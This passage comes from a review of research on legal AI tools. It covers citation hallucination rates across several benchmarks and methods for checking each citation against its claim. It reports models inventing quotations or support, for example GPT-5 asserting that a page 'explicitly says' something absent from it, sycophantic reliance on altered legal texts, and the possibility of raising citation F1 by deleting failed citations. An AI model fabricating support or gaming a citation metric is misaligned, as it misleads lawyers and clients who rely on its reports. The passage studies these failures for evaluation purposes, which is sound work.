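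This shows that a model can know each rule and still attach it to the wrong country. It doesn't prove that familiar law displaces foreign law, because GPT-5.6 did about equally badly on China, California and Germany in the matching task, and a pull towards American law should have left California ahead. The citations were poor even when the answers were right. On the questions about a single legal system, GPT-5.6's citations scored 60.0 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous sources.

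Sometimes the model also has to guess which country the user means. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), that guess depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. An English-speaking tenant in Berlin who doesn't mention Germany could therefore get a good answer about English or American law rather than German law. *Place Matters* (2025) adds that a model that knows the law in one place may not know it equally well elsewhere, so a lawyer who has found an assistant reliable at home can't assume it will be reliable abroad.

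### Canadian statutes with and without the text

In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model depends on being given the statute. Their dataset, also called GRACE, contains 1,915 questions with reasoning and answers, based on Canadian federal legislation. The researchers used part of it to train CLeAR-4B, a small model derived from Qwen3-4B, to answer from a supplied statute. They then asked both models 195 questions about other statutes, once with the text and once without.

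Section recall is the share of the statutory sections in the reference answer that the model also cited. If the reference answer relies on four sections and the model cites three of them, its recall is 75%. The researchers also searched the statute for every passage the models put in quotation marks and counted any they could not trace as unsupported.

| | CLeAR-4B, statute supplied | CLeAR-4B, statute withheld | Qwen3-4B, statute supplied | Qwen3-4B, statute withheld |
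|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section recall | 78.1% | 16.5% | 57.9% | 9.8% |
| Unsupported quotations | 19.5% | 83.2% | 21.1% | 96.7% |

Without the statute, CLeAR-4B still produced 273 quotations, about 227 of them unsupported. Even with the statute, about a fifth of its quotations were unsupported. The model had been trained to quote, and it kept doing so without a source. Xu and colleagues point out that such fluent answers are harder to recognize as unreliable than the incomplete or malformed ones that Qwen3-4B often gave.

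The experiment withholds the statute rather than altering it, so it shows how little of this law the models could recall, but not whether they would follow the statute or their memory if the two disagreed. Another AI model wrote the reference answers, and the planned review by a Canadian legal expert was not finished in time. Much larger models presumably remember more Canadian law, but the result gives a good idea of what may happen when a search fails to find the statute and a small model answers anyway.

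### Following a document that is wrong

An assistant that never departs from its documents will repeat their mistakes. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in 2024 a search engine told people to put glue on pizza because it had faithfully followed a joke on a forum. They also tested two models on general-knowledge questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. When the context contained a false answer, the models answered correctly only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, although their instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge.

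Legal texts seem to have a similar effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about how EU laws repeal, correct or extend one another, then altered details in the supplied texts, such as the date a law took effect. Although the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, they tended to rely too much on the altered texts, and larger models were more susceptible.

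Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule for choosing between document and memory can work everywhere. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If 90% of documents are right, always following them scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, but if only 40% are right, the same rule scores −0.2. Always trusting a memory that is right 70% of the time scores 0.4 in both situations. So it is better to follow the documents in the first case and the memory in the second. The size of the disagreement doesn't help the model choose, because it can be just as large whichever source is wrong.

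The argument is weaker for contracts. The wording of clause 14 determines what the clause requires, and the usual term in other leases is not evidence against it. However, the lease may not be the one in force. The argument applies fully to statutes and precedents, because an old copy can misstate the current law. Even there, the model's memory may be a poor alternative. In Pham and Tran's study, one model working without documents did worse than chance on a set of yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, getting 60% wrong.

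### Reporting the document and flagging the discrepancy

An assistant can report what the document contains and mention the conflict separately, without deciding whether the document or its memory is right. For the lease, it could write: "Clause 14 requires 45 days. Thirty days is more common, so check that this is the signed version." If the German tenant's lawyer had supplied an old copy of the statute, the assistant could write that the copy requires a signed letter but that the law may have changed in January 2025. It should not add a citation to the claim it remembers unless it has found a source for that claim. Otherwise it would again be attaching a source to a memory.

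This separates the question of what the document requires from the question of whether it is the right document. The lawyer can check the first by reading the clause, and the flag gives her a reason to investigate the second.

The rule only works if the assistant notices the conflict and mentions it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to review answers that cited internet technical standards, some of them replaced by newer ones. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards. In one condition they also saw an entry from an incomplete register, which wrongly listed the replaced standard as in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

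| Model | Both standards, no register | Both standards, incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In most of the missed cases, the models raised no concern. Warning them that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. These were not legal documents, but a law firm's filing system could mislead an assistant in the same way by marking a superseded lease as "current".

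False alarms are the main objection to flagging. In the review of 200 leases, where 45 days was the usual term, the buyer's lawyer would want flags on the 20 unusual leases. But if the model wrongly remembered 30 days as usual, it would flag at least the 180 ordinary leases, and she would soon stop reading the flags. In a lease review, the assistant should probably flag a clause only when it differs from the other leases in the same file, which it can check without using its memory. A possible change in the law deserves a flag even if the model is unsure, because missing it can hurt the client far more than spending a few minutes checking.

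The order of steps also matters, because a model that reads the document first tends to repeat it and lose what it remembered, while a model that first states what it remembers is more likely to stick to that. Pham and Tran's system collects the model's knowledge in a separate step, then has the model state what the context contains, what the model knows, and how the two relate. On questions that one model could answer unaided, the system raised the share of correct answers after a false context from 8.2% to 67.0%. On the housing statutes, where the model knew little, it did worse than having the model simply read the documents.

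When the lawyer needs one answer, such as the last day the tenant can give notice, she should use the signed lease. If she can't yet tell whether a later amendment exists, having the assistant flag the disagreement may still let her choose a course that is safe either way. For example, 45 days' notice also satisfies a 30-day clause, and a signed letter would have been valid under both versions of the German statute.

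## How often legal AI tools give answers their sources do not support

To measure how often an assistant gives the right answer but cites the wrong source, researchers have to score answers and citations separately. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) reports a test that did this for four models on questions about statutes. When the models answered correctly, they frequently failed to cite the provision listed in the answer key, and they frequently cited it when they answered incorrectly, so neither score can be used in place of the other.

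### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

The best-known figures come from Magesh and colleagues, who put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in the spring of 2024. The tools were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers preregistered the questions, putting them on record before running them, so they couldn't choose questions based on the tools' performance. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

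People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, first marking it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted a partly complete answer as correct if nothing in it was wrong. If an answer was correct, they checked its citations. An answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for the right to same-sex marriage would be misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning. In this study, "ungrounded" means the answer cites nothing.

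The researchers combined these grades into three categories. An accurate answer is correct and grounded, a hallucinated one is incorrect or misgrounded, and an incomplete one is a refusal or is ungrounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

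Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. Among complete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that GPT-4, which the researchers tested without documents, hallucinated on 43% of all questions.

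The range of 17% to 33% includes answers that got the law wrong as well as answers that stated it correctly but cited something that didn't support it. It is therefore only an upper limit on how often the second kind of error occurred, though writers often quote it as the rate of bad citations.

Many of the errors were hard to see without opening the source. Lexis+ AI described a rule about car searches from *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* for it, a real case on the same subject that overturned *Arturo D.* Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case with no citation at all. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, added citations in a second pass, and left out any case that Westlaw's own citator had flagged as bad law. If so, the second pass left the overruled rule in the answer but removed the citation that could have alerted the reader.

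The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often because it found useful documents but misread them. In several examples, it reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

### How the companies responded

The only Thomson Reuters product in the results Magesh and colleagues first released was Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by the company's own lawyers rather than on cases and statutes. This made it a poor test of what Thomson Reuters could do. The company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but granted access after the release. The researchers then added it to the study and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. They also rechecked every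 answer they had marked as hallucinated, which changed almost nothing. Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy, for example, rose from 19% to 20%.

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests, and the study doesn't cover it. The company said it had not promised perfection, only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues doubt even the claim about citations, because another writer reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI was citing cases from 2025.

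Lawyers' everyday questions may well be easier than the test questions. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use, which only the vendors could work out. They chose hard questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unclear, and because vendors had claimed to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. The results refute that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that a lawyer using Westlaw in 2024 should have expected one answer in three to be bad.

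Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, so longer answers had more chances to include one.

### Commercial tools since then

*Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 17% to 33% rate for commercial legal research tools, although it comes from product versions more than two years old. The current versions may well be better. The paper also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

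*VLAIR* (2025) is the largest newer test to score sources separately. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, asked ChatGPT and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions about American law. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

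The graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy and three for authoritativeness. An answer earned three points for authoritativeness if it cited the sources in the reference answer, and two if its sources were valid but weaker, such as a lower court's decision. It earned one if only some of its citations supported it, and none if nothing it cited did. The answer "45 days, clause 9" would score three for accuracy and zero for authoritativeness.

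LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal AI tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. For authoritativeness, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. On a question that required a survey of all 50 states, both ChatGPT and the lawyers answered completely and correctly but cited only a handful of public sources.

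A score of 80% is an average of 2.4 points out of three, not the share of answers that were correct. LLRX reads it as that share when it warns that roughly one response in five contains errors. A tool could score 80% by getting full marks on 80% of the questions and zero on the rest. It could also get three points on 40% of the questions and two on the other 60%. In that case, every conclusion would be correct, but most of the answers would contain a small error or omission. The averages also don't show how often a correct answer had bad sources, because that depends on which answers lost points.

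The three largest vendors are missing from these results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before it publishes, as it did for its first report in February 2025, which covered seven tasks such as summarizing documents but not legal research. Lexis+ AI withdrew from that report, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Vendors who expect a bad result have a reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

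Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw and Lexis+ AI on a narrower task, using the feature each offers for surveying the law of all 50 states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a list that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile by hand. Westlaw's tool agreed with the list 58% of the time, and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw found 91% of the laws on the list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, and 31% of its "yes" answers were wrong.

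These scores don't cover citations, but some of the examples do. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw wrongly answered "yes" and cited unrelated sections. For Alabama, it correctly answered "yes" but added references that didn't settle the question.

The Labor Department's list also had gaps, such as missing self-employment programs or laws in five states. When the researchers allowed for such omissions, the accuracy of STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build, rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the accuracy of those tools may be somewhat higher than reported. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters, which forced the researchers to cut most of the context from their questions.

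None of this shows how often the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools, the two products that dominate American legal research, currently give answers their sources do not support, though there are individual accounts of such answers. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with public defenders, one defender described asking the tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence. An answer might report that the state's courts were split and cite a case as allowing the defence under certain conditions, when the case contained nothing of the kind. The defender thought this happened often, and that impression is a reason to measure the rate.

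### Legal RAG Bench

Independent researchers who build a system themselves can examine it more closely, because they can see which passages the model received. Butler and Butler did this for Legal RAG Bench, published in March 2026. They split the Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges in the Australian state of Victoria, into 4,876 passages. They picked passages at random and wrote 100 questions, each meant to require one particular passage. They avoided the passage's own wording so that a search for matching words would not be enough to find it. Legal experts wrote a full answer to each question.

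They combined three search models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and gave all six systems the same questions. Each answer received three scores of 1 or 0:

- Correctness is 1 if the reference answer follows from the system's answer.
- Groundedness is 1 if the passages given to the model support the answer, even if they are the wrong passages.
- Retrieval accuracy is 1 if the search returned the passage the question was written from.

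They then sorted the errors in a fixed order. An ungrounded answer is a hallucination, even if it is correct. A grounded but incorrect answer is a retrieval error if the search missed the right passage and a reasoning error if the search found it. In the tenant's example, suppose clause 14 requires 45 days from the tenant and 60 days from the landlord, and the system also holds a neighbour's lease with a 30-day period.

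| What the search returns | What the model answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 14 | The tenant must give 45 days | No error |
| Only the repairs clause | The tenant must give 45 days (from memory) | Hallucination |
| Only the neighbour's clause | The tenant must give 30 days | Retrieval error |
| Clause 14 | The landlord must give 60 days | Reasoning error |

Butler and Butler put groundedness first because they think being able to verify an answer matters at least as much as its truth. As a result, their "hallucination" category can include misreadings. If the model received clause 14 and answered that the tenant must give 60 days' notice, the passage would not support the answer, so strictly this would be a hallucination rather than a reasoning error.

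GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini Embedding 001 as the search model had the lowest scores of the six systems for correctness and groundedness. It was correct on 73% of the questions and grounded on 82%. These two figures don't show how many answers were both, but they do set limits. At most 73% can be both, if every correct answer was also grounded. The minimum comes from assuming as little overlap as possible:

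73% + 82% − 100% = 55%

Between 55% and 73% of the answers were both correct and grounded, and up to 18% were correct but ungrounded. The other 27% were incorrect, so the paper's total error rate for this system must be between 27% and 45%.

Butler and Butler's table of scores does not include the joint figure for correctness and groundedness, which has to be read off their chart of error rates as the share left after the three kinds of error. They found that the search model clearly affected this figure, but found no statistically detectable effect of the language model. For better systems, the separate scores are enough to place the joint figure within a narrow range. Gemini 3.1 Pro with Kanon 2 Embedder scored 95% for correctness and 95% for groundedness, so at most 5% of its answers were correct but ungrounded.

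### Correct answers without the right passage

In four of the six systems, correctness was at least 20 percentage points higher than retrieval accuracy. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's search model was correct on 77 questions, but the search found the right passage for only 52, so it must have answered at least 25 correctly without that passage.

The main explanation must be that other passages in the book contained enough to support the answer. Butler and Butler marked only one passage per question as the right one, and a legal guide covers the same point in several places. The model may have answered a few questions from memory, since it has probably read a good deal of criminal law. But only four of this system's 100 answers were ungrounded, so the retrieved passages supported at least 21 of those 25. Retrieval accuracy therefore understates how often the search found something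 useful.

A model can still answer from memory, and if the passage it receives happens to agree, the answer will count as grounded. The three scores cannot detect this post-rationalization because none of them tests whether the passage influenced the answer.

GPT-5.2 seems to have relied more on unsupported material when the search was poor. 97% of its answers were grounded with Kanon 2 Embedder, which found the right passage for 86 questions, compared with 82% with the Google search model, which found it for 53. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of grounded answers fell only from 95% to 92%. A vendor could therefore make a product less faithful by changing its search, even if it keeps the same language model.

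The main reason for caution is that Butler and Butler's company sells Kanon 2 Embedder, the search model that ranks first by a wide margin. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so others can check the result. They also chose questions that avoid the wording of the passages, which may suit their model. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, and the company's internal review found that its grades were 99% accurate. It gave its own answers slightly lower average scores than Gemini's, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them.

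### European law, claim by claim

In a long answer, only one statement out of a dozen may lack support, so some researchers split answers into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. *CanLegalRAGBench* does this for Canadian case law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) does it for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and for Luxembourg's Civil Code, which is in French.

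*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) describes ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark of 317 questions and answers, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the Civil Code. GPT-4 wrote them, and a legal expert checked them. The researchers tested eight systems, which combined four language models with two search methods, BM25, which searches for matching words, and E5, which compares meanings. Each system gave its model ten passages per question. A program then compared every claim in the answer with the reference answer and the passages, and counted the claim as a hallucination if neither supported it.

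The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one. The table shows the best and worst systems on each law by answer-level rate. (Two other systems tied with BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR.)

| Law | System | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | BM25 with GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GDPR | E5 with Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 48.3% |
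| Civil Code | BM25 with GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Civil Code | BM25 with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 45.8% |

The same GPT-5 answers on the GDPR can thus be described as 1.5% or 20.1% hallucinated. They contained about 18 claims on average. If each claim had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in an answer would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 24%

Of the 149 answers, 119 had no hallucinated claims, 15 had one, and 15 had more. The share with at least one was 20.1%, close to the estimate based on the error rate per claim. With only six claims per answer, the same error rate would give about 9%. The answer-level rate is more useful to a lawyer who will use the whole answer, while the claim-level rate better indicates how much she will have to correct.

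ClaimRAG-LAW also reports a "self-knowledge" score, which comes close to measuring correct but ungrounded statements. It is the share of claims that match the reference answer but have no support in the passages. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, it was 8.6% of all claims. About 59.5% of the claims matched the reference answer, so roughly one in seven of those apparently came from outside the passages. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the Civil Code, it was only about one in a hundred. ClaimRAG-LAW's hallucination rates exclude these claims, whereas Legal RAG Bench would count an answer that depended on them as a hallucination.

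"Correct" here means only that the reference answer supports the claim. If GPT-5 added a true detail that was in neither the reference answer nor the passages, the program would count it as a hallucination.

The program also makes mistakes, as Das and colleagues found when they compared its labels with their expert's. When it labelled a passage as neither supporting nor contradicting a claim about the Civil Code, the expert agreed only 53% of the time. When it labelled a claim about the GDPR as contradicted, the expert agreed less than 3% of the time. The later study also gives "strict" rates, which are supposed to count only contradicted claims and so should never exceed the ordinary rates. The strict rates are best ignored, because the strict answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the Civil Code is 16.6%, twice the ordinary one, and the paper does not explain why.

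Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems and 142 new questions that a legal expert wrote by hand. The small Llama model again did badly, which broadly supports their conclusion that the systems ranked much as before. But the answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the Civil Code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, no better than one of the Llama systems. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest rate on both laws, at 4.2% and 8.5%. A lawyer who chose the best system from the first test would have had much worse results on the second, even though the laws and the scoring were the same.

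### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Scoring the same answers under each study's rules is the simplest way to show the problem. In the first case below, the assistant finds clause 14, answers "45 days" and cites the repairs clause. In the second, the search misses clause 14, and the assistant answers "45 days" from memory without a citation.

| Study | Finds clause 14, cites repairs clause | Misses clause 14, cites nothing |
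|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
| Vals AI | Accuracy 3 of 3, authoritativeness 0 of 3 | Accuracy 3 of 3, authoritativeness 0 of 3 |
| Butler and Butler | No error | Hallucination |
| Das and colleagues | No hallucination | No hallucination |

Magesh and colleagues reach the opposite verdict from Butler and Butler on both answers. Butler and Butler don't check which passage the assistant cites, so their benchmark would miss a citation that doesn't support its claim, which is the first error a lawyer checking the citation would notice. To catch such errors, a study has to score each citation against its claim.

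The questions differ as well. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, and that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the premise. Das and colleagues found that such questions were particularly difficult for many of the systems they tested. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. A benchmark with more false-premise questions would therefore make the first group of systems look better and the second look worse.

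LLRX concludes that the best legal tools hallucinate between 15% and 25% of the time, though it warns that exact percentages go out of date within months and that the patterns matter more. No single study it describes produced that range, which seems to combine Lexis+ AI's 17%, a share of answers, with the accuracy points that tools lost in the Vals test.

Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. Lexis+ AI did better than Westlaw on the same 202 questions, with the same rules and graders, so that difference is probably real. But the result applies to the products as they were in the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis had already released a new version by the time the study appeared in a journal.

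## Scoring each citation in a legal answer

A test of groundedness can miss a citation to the repairs clause. To catch it, a checker has to compare each statement in the answer with only the source cited for it. Researchers have begun to automate this check for legal answers, usually with a second language model.

### From an answer to a score

The checker first splits the answer into claims. The sentence "The tenant must give 45 days' written notice, and the landlord must return her deposit within 30 days" contains three: the length of the notice, its form, and the deadline for the deposit. If the sentence ends with a citation to clause 14, that clause may support the first claim but not the other two.

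*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) describes a system of the same name that answers legal questions by searching the web, and a method for checking its citations. The checker is a model that splits each answer into claims, skipping rhetoric, conclusions and restatements of the question. It then compares each claim with only the source cited for it. If a claim cites clause 9 but only clause 14 supports it, the checker must not pass the claim, even if the search also returned clause 14. Suppose an answer about the tenant's lease contains 20 claims, which the checker labels as follows.

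| Label | What the checker finds | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The cited source bears out the whole claim | 9 |
| Partly supported | The source bears out only part of the claim | 3 |
| Unsupported | The source opens but does not bear out the claim | 2 |
| Unreachable | The link is dead or the source is invented | 1 |
| No citation | The claim has no source attached | 5 |

A sixth label covers failures of the checker itself, which did not occur in the study. Strict precision is the share of cited claims that have full support, and strict recall is the share of all claims that do:

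precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.60

recall = 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45

F1 combines the two in a way that stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.45 ÷ (0.60 + 0.45) ≈ 0.51

The measures give no credit for a partly supported claim. They also count an unreachable source as a failure, so a system can't raise its score by inventing links that don't open.

An assistant can raise its F1 score without providing better evidence, by deleting citations. If the assistant removed the six citations that failed, precision would rise to 1.00, recall would stay at 0.45, and F1 would rise from 0.51 to 0.62, even though no more claims would be supported. The higher score is partly fair, since a wrong citation wastes more of a reader's time than a missing one.

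Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced these measures in a somewhat different form in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They scored recall by sentence, and a sentence passed if its cited passages together supported it. They scored precision by citation, and a citation failed if its passage neither supported the sentence alone nor was needed alongside the others. Suppose "the tenant must give 45 days' notice in writing" cites clause 14 for the period, clause 20 for the writing requirement, and clause 9, which is irrelevant. Recall for that sentence is 1, and precision is two out of three. Yuan and Wang write that they adopt the measures verbatim, but they count claims for both recall and precision, so F1 scores from the two studies can't be compared.

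The 2023 study showed that correctness is a poor guide to citation quality. On one set of Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT scored 40.4 for correctness and 73.6 for citation recall when it received passages to read. When it answered from memory and a program attached the closest passage afterwards, it scored 38.3 for correctness and 26.7 for citation recall.

### Equal accuracy, unequal citations

Yuan and Wang first posted their study in September 2025 and revised it in 2026. For one test, they wrote 50 multiple-choice questions that depend on recent changes in American law, such as Congress raising the standard deduction for the 2025 tax year to $15,750. All the systems in this test used GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the citations.

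Without search, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. A simple RAG system that searched once before answering scored 90%, and so did the model with its built-in web search. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss the difference in their citations. The RAG system's citation F1 was 0.75, while the built-in search's was 0.22. The built-in search nearly always supplied a citation, but when the checker fetched the cited pages, most did not support the claim.

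The other test used 100 bar exam questions, which mostly call for applying settled rules. L-MARS adds a checking loop to the search. A judge model assesses whether any result contains a specific rule, statute or holding on the issue. If none does, it writes a better query, and the system searches again, up to three times in all. A further version also tries to replace links that the checker can't open.

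| System | Accuracy | Claims with full support | Claims with no citation | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 74% | 0% | 99% | 0.00 |
| One search | 71% | 11% | 34% | 0.13 |
| Checking loop | 76% | 24% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Loop with link repair | 69% | 23% | 37% | 0.29 |

The loop roughly doubled F1 from a very low base, and the improvement was statistically clear. Even with the loop, 54% of all claims cited a page that did not support them, slightly more than with a single search. About 27% of citations fully supported their claims. The published prompt may partly explain these results, because it tells the model to use the sources "together with your legal knowledge", which invites post-rationalization.

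Link repair cut unreachable sources from 2.4% of claims to 0.9%, as intended. Its higher F1 is weak evidence of improvement, because the difference from the loop was within the range of chance and the number of supported claims fell from 147 to 135. When the system found no replacement for a dead link, it dropped the citation, the same kind of deletion that raised F1 in the lease example.

### A human check that fell short

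All these scores depend on a model's judgment of whether a page supports a claim. To test that judgment, Yuan and Wang had a person label 65 of the bar exam claims without seeing the model's labels. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.458, below the minimum of 0.55 they had set in advance.

Most of the disagreement was about whether a page could be opened. The person could not open 15 of the 20 pages that the model had reached, and the model had marked 10 of the 15 pages that the person opened as unreachable. Websites block some visitors and change over time, so two accurate checks on different days can give different results. The sample also had a far larger share of unreachable links than the full audit, because the researchers drew equal numbers of claims for each label. This makes the overall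 agreement look worse than it would in ordinary answers. But on the 35 claims where neither the model nor the person had reported a dead link, kappa was 0.518, still below the minimum.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with Gemini more closely, at 0.683 on a different set of 57 claims. This agreement is only weak reassurance because two models can make the same mistake. The human check is also limited because one person did all of it, using another AI model to fetch the pages and pick out passages.

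Yuan and Wang ask readers to trust the comparisons between systems and not the labels themselves. This is reasonable if the checker makes the same mistakes about every system. It probably does for the loop and the single search, which work in much the same way, so the loop very likely improved the citations, but 24% is not a reliable figure for the share of claims with support. The gap between 0.75 and 0.22 is less certain than its size suggests, because the checker apparently judged the built-in search by fetching its pages afresh, while it could match the RAG system's citations to text already retrieved. The person and the model disagreed most on the page-fetching step, and the human check did not cover those 50 questions. The built-in search was probably worse, but perhaps not by that much.

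### How well models check citations

A more direct way to test a checker is to give it citations known to be wrong. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and changed either the whole case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations, each given the passage and the text of the cited page, caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

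Citing the wrong page of the right case is like citing the tenant's repairs clause. The document is right and the general subject fits, but the passage does not support the claim. In one example, a brief quoted a case for the idea that statements "must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very similar to the quotation. It invented similar support for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught most of these errors.

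Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time. Allowing for these citations would raise the detection rates somewhat, but not enough to make the checkers dependable.

Telling the models to look for the exact support on the page helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also led them to flag more good citations. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 69% of wrong pages, up from 56%, while its false alarms on good citations rose from 12% to 17%. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the higher rates, GPT-5 would catch three or four of the five and also flag about 16 good ones. The lawyer would check about 20 citations instead of 100, but would still file one or two bad ones.

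In practice, a checker also has to find the source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave models search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Wrong page numbers were again the hardest to find, and GPT-5 caught about half of them.

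Missing data was part of the cause. Many official page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A checker can therefore mark a lawyer's genuine citation as invented because the case is behind a paywall. The tools did find more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the briefs before language models were in common use.

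In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker into the assistant, so that each answer comes with a verdict on every claim. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 of those claims, and the researchers compared the checker's verdicts with the labels for the 131 on which the annotators agreed. The annotators considered 80% of the claims it flagged to be poorly supported, and it flagged 88% of all the claims they considered poorly supported, giving an F1 of 0.84.

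That figure overstates how well the tool would work for a lawyer. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, so the tool had already flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that the annotators found fault with about 11 of the 35 claims that the tool had passed as supported. In an ordinary answer, where a tool passes many more claims than it flags, that error rate would leave many weak citations unmarked. The tool was also poor at identifying the type of fault, and its choice among the four verdicts matched the annotators' on only 46% of the claims.

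The annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so they could not notice any it had left out. Yuan and Wang's method has the same weakness, because a model decides what counts as a claim. If the model drops the sentence with the worst citation, every score goes up.

### Existence, fidelity and applicability

A checker that asks only whether a source supports a claim lumps together several different mistakes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, a benchmark from July 2026, separate them. They had AI systems write 72 long research reports on Chinese law, and scored every statute and case cited in them on three points:

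- Existence: can the checker find the source in legal databases?
- Fidelity: does the report describe the source accurately, including its conditions and exceptions?
- Applicability: does the source support the particular statement that cites it?

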